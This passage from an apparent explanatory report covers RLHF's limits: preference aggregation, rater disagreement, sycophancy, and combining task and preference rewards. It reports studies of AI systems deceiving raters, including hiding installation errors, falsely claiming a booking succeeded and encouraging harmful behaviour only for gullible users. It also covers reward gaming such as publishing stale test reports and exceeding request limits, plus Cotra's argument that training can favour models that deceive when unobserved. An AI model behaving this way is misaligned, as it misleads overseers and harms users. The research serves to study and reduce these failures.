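This is 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5. At s = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference follows it more than 99% of the time, yet even the best method could give users only 39% of the value they might have had.

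RLHF does worse than this minimum. When s is large, its worst case is at least about twice as bad, even with no limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model. When the policy has to stay close to the starting model, the worst case can grow exponentially with s. DPO has the same weakness. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum. Instead of using a single score, it looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it can give each of the three answers some of the time instead of ranking them.

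These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller on ordinary data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used real ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix of coffees, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. The paper's own method, which can give different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08.

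Personalising works well for coffee because each person's choice affects only them. A policy that learned what landlords like could reach a distortion of 1 among landlords by writing frightening letters to tenants. All of these results measure an answer's value only to the people who receive or compare it. The effect on tenants counts only if they are among those people, or if the landlords care about them.

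### When the experts disagree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested the expectation that experts would disagree less on a question of safety. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered invented messages from people in distress, and three certified psychiatrists each rated all 360 answers on eight factors using the same rubric.

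The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention deficit disorder. The differences were consistent, with psychiatrists' average ratings differing by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

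In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put immediate safety first, one wanted above all to keep the person engaged, and one emphasised cultural background. The researchers conclude that averaging such ratings produces an arithmetic compromise that may not match any psychiatrist's idea of good care. More raters would make the average more precise without solving this problem.

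Three psychiatrists are enough to show that principled disagreement exists, but not how common each approach is in the profession. The study also used marks rather than comparisons, which would have removed any disagreement that came only from one psychiatrist marking more strictly than another. Some disagreement would probably have remained. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might prefer an answer that sends the person straight to a crisis line, while one who values engagement might prefer an answer that keeps them talking.

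### Whether preferences are values

Some critics think that better data and fairer aggregation wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which is that a preference isn't a value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that a preference only ranks one option above another, while values such as honesty or health have richer content. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, a person has to work out what someone is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. People form preferences from values like these, often on the spot. Without knowing the reasons behind a preference, one can't reliably predict what the person would endorse in a new situation.

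A second argument is that a single score can't represent some choices between values. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may find that neither option is better. Giving both the same score would misrepresent this, because a slightly higher salary in one country would then decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward model has to score all answers on one scale, so it sets a trade-off between, say, kindness and candour that the raters may never have accepted.

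The third argument is that preferences can be bad. Rational choice theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose training an AI system to meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while using an AI system. When a system satisfies a person's stated wishes, observers can't tell from that satisfaction whether the system respected those wishes or shaped them.

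Research practice gives these critics some support. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% didn't specify whose values. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper was more precise than most, stating that the model was aligned mostly with the preferences of its raters and researchers, not with human values more broadly.

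The first figure is rough because the two people who annotated each paper agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is only 0.22 on a scale that corrects for chance. The sample is also skewed towards preferences, because the researchers drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of them landmarks of RLHF. However, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, also found that definitions were often shallow or missing.

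A method can work without a philosophical definition behind it, and RLHF produced less harmful assistants. But a team that hasn't named the values it wants can't check whether the reward model learned them. Revel and colleagues could measure harmlessness because Anthropic had named it as a goal.

### How defenders of human feedback can reply

The simplest reply is that choices are evidence of values, even if they aren't values themselves. A reward model can learn about honesty from thousands of choices between honest and dishonest answers, much as a doctor learns about an illness from its symptoms. The large shift in the score for harmlessness supports this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI system could in principle infer values from decisions, but doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest also using what language models have already learned about evaluative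 words from human writing. Reward models do this to some extent, since developers build them from language models, but the comparisons still have to include cases that distinguish one value from another.

Developers can also tell raters which standard to apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much these instructions matter, using Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each reward model, they counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

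| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A clear instruction about harm had a very large effect, but much of it disappeared when the two standards were combined into one score. The last row shows the researchers' partial remedy. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range is wide when the two standards conflict. Judging answers by the low end of the range penalises those that are helpful by one standard but harmful by the other. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices, even though the reward model never learned which instruction a rater had followed.

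The psychiatrists applied their shared rubric differently despite similar training. Instructions narrow the question that raters answer, but raters still have to interpret them in hard cases.

A third reply is that developers can choose the method of aggregation deliberately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, should guide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how developers combine it. Some improvements take little extra work. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can reveal far more than one. Suppose a population splits evenly between two answers. The raters may be indifferent, or half may strongly favour each answer. One comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases. If the same people then answer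 a similar question, indifferent raters will often switch sides and committed ones seldom will. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

With that information, developers could pursue goals other than the highest average. One answer might be worth 2 points to every rater, while a second is worth 3 points to half of them and 1 point to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about fairness would pick the first. People have to choose the goal themselves, though they can use social choice theory to work out exactly what follows from each one.

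### Which limits better engineering can remove

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the method's problems into tractable ones, which developers could solve by doing RLHF better, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome. The researchers admit that the boundary is not sharp. The table shows how they classify the problems that bear most directly on values.

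| Problem | Kind |
|---|---|
| Raters don't represent the wider population | Tractable |
| Some raters hold harmful views | Tractable |
| A malicious rater corrupts the data | Tractable |
| Comparisons omit how strongly people feel, and richer feedback costs more or is less consistent | Fundamental |
| One person's values don't fit a reward function | Fundamental |
| A single reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental |
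| A reward model can learn the wrong standard from correct labels | Fundamental |

The choice of raters matters. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause is unclear. They suspect that OpenAI affected the data by selecting raters who agreed with its researchers. About 68% of Anthropic's raters were white. A developer can change the makeup of its rater pool by hiring differently.

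The Pell Grant example shows the limits of hiring more representative raters. If the company's raters include too few low-income students, it can recruit more. But if low-income students are only a fifth of applicants, a perfectly representative group of raters would still vote four to one against mentioning the grant, and the reward model would still learn to leave it out.

The problems listed as fundamental are fundamental to RLHF, not to human feedback in general. Since 2023, researchers have found ways around some of them, mostly in theory or in small experiments. Nash learning trains on the same human comparisons but has no reward model, so it falls outside the definition of RLHF. Giving different groups different answers relaxes the assumption that one standard fits everybody. Asking each rater for more than one comparison recovers some of the missing information about how strongly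 they prefer one answer to another.

None of these methods can settle the psychiatrists' disagreement. A model that talks to suicidal people has to favour either immediate safety or continued engagement when the two conflict, and a developer who averages the ratings chooses a mixture of the two without deciding whether that mixture is good care.

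## Why raters sometimes reward flattery and convincing errors

The psychiatrists disagreed about answers they understood. Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong, because they choose the output they believe is better. Training on their choices reinforces anything that raises their opinion of an output, whether or not it improves the output.

Suppose an agent prepares a company's accounts and finds £400 that it can't explain. It could trace the money, report the gap, or invent an expense that makes the totals match. Tracing takes many steps and often fails. A rater who reads only the finished accounts can't tell an invented expense from a successful trace and prefers either to a reported gap, so the invented expense gets the top score every time.

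Raters are most likely to reward flattery and convincing errors when they have little time, lack expertise, or can't see the result of the work. A more accurate reward model reduces overoptimisation, but it doesn't reduce this problem because it only predicts the raters' mistaken choices better.

### Judging work from an incomplete view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters can't see everything the agent did. In the paper's model, a rater sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The rater then compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF trains the policy to maximise this expected value instead of the value of what really happened.

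The main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −3, and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and successes always appear in the log. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance it never tried, so an empty log is worth −0.6 on average.

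| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.7 |

RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. The agent would get a higher reward for showing them only if the rater thought that more than two-thirds of empty logs hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. Too much suspicion from the rater causes the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. For example, it might fill the log with details nobody wants because the rater doubts that a task succeeded when the log shows nothing. The researchers prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't the best, and would reject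 the best one, the chosen policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

One remedy is to include the rater's beliefs when fitting the reward. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what the rater believes, and even then some information is missing. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show which behavior the rater would prefer.

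### Flattery in the comparisons

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear when the facts or good judgment call for something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

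To see whether human choices encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

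A second test used 266 common misconceptions. When the preference model behind Claude 2 compared a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception with a bare correction, it scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

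Later measurements suggest that the bias in human choices is smaller and more uneven. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. Their team at Meta used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

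| Comparisons | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website, judging answers to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

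In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. A reward model could still learn from those cases to reward agreement in general. The preference also depended on who was choosing. In the last column, Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured agreement with claims that deserved correction, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the correction.

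### Whether preference training makes sycophancy worse

A small bias in the reward can become a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). For a user who holds a false belief, this gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers) / (the same average over correcting answers).

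Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points higher than every correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 41% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.25. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 0.25 reaches just 7%, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

Rare answers can also reverse the effect of training. Suppose corrections all score 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, the most charming ones, score 3. Corrections then score higher on average, and gentle training at β = 2 lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 28%. Stronger training at β = 0.25 favors the charming answers so heavily that agreement exceeds 99%. A developer who checks only average scores would miss this reversal.

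Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by writing prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy overall if corrections score higher on most prompts. Sharma and colleagues had seen similarly mixed effects. Selecting answers with Claude 2's preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others.

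Sycophancy may also enter a model before any preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the model trained only on demonstrations already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average.

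This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source, but it doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause. All three models used DPO or a variant of it, so none was optimised against a separate reward model. The models that wrote most of Tülu 3's demonstrations may also have passed on habits from their own preference training. The largest rise after the demonstration stage was in OLMo 3, whose score for echoing opinions went from 82% to 94% during its last stage, which used verifiable rewards rather than demonstrations or preference data.

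The finished models gave up correct answers under pressure 43% to 68% of the time and sided with the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time. Larger commercial models may do better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than its predecessor. But the problem remains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Products that remember their users routinely supply such information.

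### Errors that persuade

A rater who doesn't want flattery can still approve a wrong answer if it is well argued. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more likely. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about stories and to write short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and a story of about 5,000 tokens to consult. Ten students who could program judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

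| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were hardly more correct. The story model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed all the simple tests the students thought of.

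The study became well known because its training was supposed to be ordinary, with nothing designed to encourage deception. A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes this. It reports that the reward models never received the story, so they couldn't score answers for correctness. The policy received only the story's opening. In about 87% of cases, the opening didn't contain enough to answer the question, so the policy could increase its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

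The critics reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the story short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the models didn't learn the task, but it may not fully explain the decline in the original experiment. The critics reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short.

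Wen told the critics that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had lacked it too. On that reading, the experiment is a fair test of RLHF with a judge who can't check the facts, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analyse. But it isn't good evidence about RLHF in general, and its percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often ordinary training produces persuasive errors.

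### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train on feedback from their users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is free and plentiful, but the person judging the answer is also the one who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this will make sycophancy worse, because users who hold a misconception will tend to give a low rating to an answer that corrects it.

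Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already been through safety training, and rewarded it for thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, and the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded.

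In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change. The users' background descriptions contained hints about who was gullible, but the result held without them.

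The team tried two safeguards. Mixing in conversations from safety datasets did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

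These users were artificial, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but it does not show how common such users are. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

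A milder form of the problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication.

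In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

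Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good. It also tested the update with a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but this test relied partly on thumbs ratings and so shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it.

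By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics looked good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

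OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes. It also didn't say what the older, primary reward signal consisted of, though something in it had been restraining the flattery. The episode is therefore evidence against giving users' approval too much weight, but not against every reward based on human judgment.

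### Cotra's argument about capable models

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a more serious version of this problem in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train one model on many kinds of tasks until it can do most research work. The model would learn to understand people well, including how they judge its work, because this would help with many of the tasks.

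Raters will sometimes hold false beliefs or miss a mistake. In those cases, a model that aims to look good to them gets more reward than one that is honest and helpful. If raters are wrong about 2% of a million tasks, both models get the same reward on 980,000 of them, and training favours the first on the other 20,000. Cotra calls the first model's strategy "playing the training game". When raters catch and punish a deception, a model can learn either to stop deceiving or to deceive only when nobody will notice. Good behaviour in training would therefore be weak evidence of what the model would do once people could no longer correct it.

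The argument assumes that training produces a general aim of looking good. A model could get most of the same extra reward from narrow habits, such as praising users' poems, while remaining honest elsewhere. The GPT-4o update looks more like a narrow habit, because its flattery was so crude that users complained within days. A model that understood its judges well would have avoided this. The therapy chatbot is closer to what Cotra feared, because it behaved well with everyone except the users who rewarded harm. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is closer still, though it grew during task-focused training rather than from human ratings.

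Cotra's conclusion was conditional, as her title says. It weakens if developers can make the raters wrong less often, or can reward honesty directly.

### Whether better-equipped raters close the gap

Giving judges the information they need can make a large difference. In the rerun of the story experiment, a reward model trained on the same kind of general preference data rewarded correct answers once it could read the story. Hiring more raters helps less when they share a blind spot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push raters' judgments in the same direction. Checks for disagreement between raters would not detect this shared bias.

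AI systems can also help people judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued for opposing answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't read, and they could support their claims with verified quotations. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without such help. But many questions about conduct have no equivalent fixed text to quote from.

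*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people say what they want before the model starts work. It breaks a request for a website into small multiple-choice questions that a non-expert can answer, then writes a detailed specification. In tests with simulated users, specifications produced with GPT-5 met 67% of the user's hidden requirements, compared with 50% after ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was only about five percentage points. The system doesn't help people detect a false report of what the model did.

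AI assistance can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a small model for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one whose judge played down those values. The researchers had picked values they expected to cause problems, while randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

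Sharma and colleagues tried a simple way to reward honesty directly, adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that Claude 2's preference model scored. This reduced sycophancy more than the unmodified preference model did, but much less than an ideal judge that always ranked the truth first. When the ordinary preference model chose the best of 4,096 attempts by a model told to be sycophantic, the chosen answer on the hardest misconceptions was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge. Much of the sycophancy therefore came from how the preference model ranked answers. The remaining 25% were presumably cases where none of the attempts was truthful.

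Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where agreeing answers all score 0.5 points higher than corrections, the penalty is exactly 0.5. They haven't tested the penalty in a full training run. Applying it also requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, perhaps by endorsing a false belief through omission.

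The booking assistant example shows that some kinds of dishonesty are much harder to score than others. A judge who can see the tool's error message can easily catch the false claim that the flight is booked. But the remark about the weather in New York may be true, so a judge can penalise it only by considering why the assistant made it.

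## Adding a preference reward to a task reward

Most developers train their deployed models on both a reward for finishing tasks and a reward that reflects people's preferences. The preference reward can correct for flaws in the task reward, but only if it applies to the flawed behaviour and outweighs the task reward the agent gains from that behaviour. Both conditions depend on how developers combine the two rewards.

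### Four ways to combine the rewards

The most direct way to combine a task reward and a preference reward is a weighted sum. The total reward for each output is its task reward plus w times its preference score, where the developer chooses w. Training optimizes this total, so a large enough gain in task reward can make up for a loss in the preference score.

A reward's weight in the formula may differ from its actual influence on training. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes image generators trained on both a preference score and a checklist marked 0 or 1. GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, so whichever part varies more within a group of attempts dominates the update. The researchers found the weight extremely hard to tune.

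*GDPO* (2026) identifies another problem with adding rewards together. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task and 1 for keeping a rule, and the first of its two attempts does neither. The second attempt totals 1 if it only finishes the task and 2 if it also keeps the rule. GRPO gives it an advantage of 1 in both cases, so keeping the rule adds nothing. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately and then adding them, which gives advantages of 1 and 2 before a final rescaling. With this method, the image generators improved by 10.5% on the checklist and 3.5% on a preference measure, whereas training on either reward alone made the other worse. Normalising a reward also cancels any constant that multiplies it, so developers have to apply weights after normalising.

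Developers can instead use both rewards in one training run but apply them to different prompts. NVIDIA's open recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) does this by sending each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on which environment the sample came from.

Under this arrangement, the two rewards never conflict on a single attempt, because the reward model doesn't score attempts that go to a verifier. The preference reward can therefore affect an agent's coding only if habits the agent learns on other prompts carry over.

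*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on 21 environments at once, including safety and chat, gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe losses elsewhere. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) adds that simultaneous training was less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier staged approach. But a separate safety environment doesn't by itself score how an agent behaves in the coding environment.

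Developers also commonly apply the two rewards in separate stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a smaller model in the same family on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning on many task environments, then with RLHF. Tülu 3 used the opposite order, with about a million preference pairs first and a small run on verifiable rewards last. With separate stages, a developer doesn't have to choose a weight, but the later stage may undo some of the earlier training. More stages often follow. NVIDIA uses the Nemotron 3.5 run as a starting point for specialist models. If a specialist learns a shortcut, a final model distilled from it may learn the shortcut too.

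The last option is a gate, which gives an attempt its normal task reward if a checker finds no violation and zero reward otherwise. An agent therefore cannot make up for a detected violation with better work.

Whichever method developers use, the preference reward may have little to do with conduct. A reward for natural prose, for example, gives an agent no reason to leave a colleague's files alone. Lambert describes preference training as largely concerned with style and with subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences. *GLM-5* (2026), on a Chinese open model, describes a stage that combines fixed rules, reward models that judge outcomes, and language models that act as judges. Its developers also added answers by human experts, mainly to keep the model's writing from becoming verbose and formulaic.

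### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success, a permitted strategy succeeds 60% of the time, and a forbidden shortcut succeeds 95% of the time. A checker catches violations with probability d and subtracts λ from the reward for each one it catches. The average reward is 0.60 for the permitted strategy and 0.95 − λd for the shortcut, so the shortcut has the higher average reward whenever λd is below 0.35.

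| Share of violations the checker catches | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 0.35 |
| Half | 0.70 |
| One in 5 | 1.75 |
| One in 20 | 7 |
| One in 100 | 35 |

Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how often training applies it. A penalty of 1, which cancels a whole success, is nearly three times the required amount if the checker catches every violation, but far too small if it catches one in five. When a recipe sends coding attempts only to a verifier, d is zero for those attempts, and no penalty elsewhere in the run, however large, can directly make up for that.

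A very large penalty can make the agent stop attempting the task, because checkers also flag innocent attempts. If the checker flags an innocent attempt with probability f, the permitted strategy earns 0.60 − λf, and deterring the shortcut takes a penalty above 0.35/(d − f). Doing nothing earns 0, so it beats the permitted strategy once λf exceeds 0.60. A penalty can therefore deter the shortcut without also making the agent refuse the work only if f is less than about 63% of d. For example, if the checker catches 5% of violations, it can flag at most about 3% of innocent attempts.

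The catch rate can also change during training. At λ = 2 and d = 0.2, the average penalty is 0.40, so the shortcut gets less reward on average than honest work. If the agent finds a version of the shortcut that the checker catches only one time in twenty, the average penalty falls to 0.10, and training will then favour that version over honest work.

A gate has no penalty to adjust. The shortcut's average reward is 0.95 × (1 − d), where d is the fraction of violations the checker catches. The permitted strategy averages 0.60, so the checker has to catch more than 37% of violations to make the shortcut less rewarding. At d = 0.2, the shortcut still averages 0.76.

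### When breaking a rule earns more than keeping it

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested a penalty under nearly ideal conditions, with a program that recorded every violation. Each task had a permitted solution that met the basic goal and a forbidden one that earned more than any permitted strategy could. Shen verified both properties by running example solutions through the tools the agent would use.

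In one group of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs using an outside service, and its instructions limit how many requests it may make. Requests beyond the limit still go through and get more real work done. In another group, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report, but it can publish an old passing report instead. The instructions always state the rules.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. One version was trained on the task reward alone, and another also lost 1 point if its record contained any violation. Because the program detected every violation, the penalty only had to exceed the gap between the highest reward possible with a violation and the highest possible without one. The table gives results for the tasks with a request limit, based on 48 attempts per model at each limit.

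| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and earned more than any permitted strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Average work done under a tight limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Average work done under a generous limit | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Training on the task reward made the model better at the job but also more likely to break the limit. A developer who tested it only under the generous limit would have seen only the improvement. The model trained with the penalty did almost as much work when it had permission, so it had learned to follow the limit rather than just to make fewer requests.

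On the software repairs, the task reward itself was faulty because it depended on the published report. Training raised reported scores close to the maximum, while the actual repairs got worse. Attempts with a violation rose from 1 of 48 to all 48.

Making the harmful incentive rarer delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. Shen trained one model entirely on tasks that offered a profitable violation, and another on a mixture in which only a quarter of tasks did. After equal amounts of training, the rate of profitable violations on the request-limit tasks was 81.3% for the first model and 18.8% for the second. With further training, the second model's rate reached 97.9%. A model may therefore learn a shortcut from a real training set even if most of the tasks are sound.

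The penalty was much less effective on a model that had already learned the shortcut. Shen continued training such a model with and without the penalty. The version trained with the penalty still broke the request limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for the version trained without it.

Results on unfamiliar tasks were uneven. In one new workflow, the owner changed the rules partway through, so the agent had to renew a report and an approval before publishing. The penalty-trained model did this correctly in 89% of attempts, compared with 53% for the model trained on task reward alone and 67% for the original model. When the workflow also included changing permissions to use an outside vendor, the penalty-trained model succeeded in 56% of attempts, the task-reward model in 45% and the original in 42%. In a separate test, Shen trained models only on software repairs and then gave them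 budgeting tasks. The penalty-trained model overspent in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the original model, while the model trained without the penalty overspent in 46. The penalty kept task training from increasing overspending but didn't reduce it below the original model's level.

These experiments show that a small model can learn to respect stated limits from a single number at the end of each attempt. They also depend on a perfect record of violations. A program can count requests, but it can't as easily tell whether a letter to a tenant is a threat.

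### Helpfulness training after safety training

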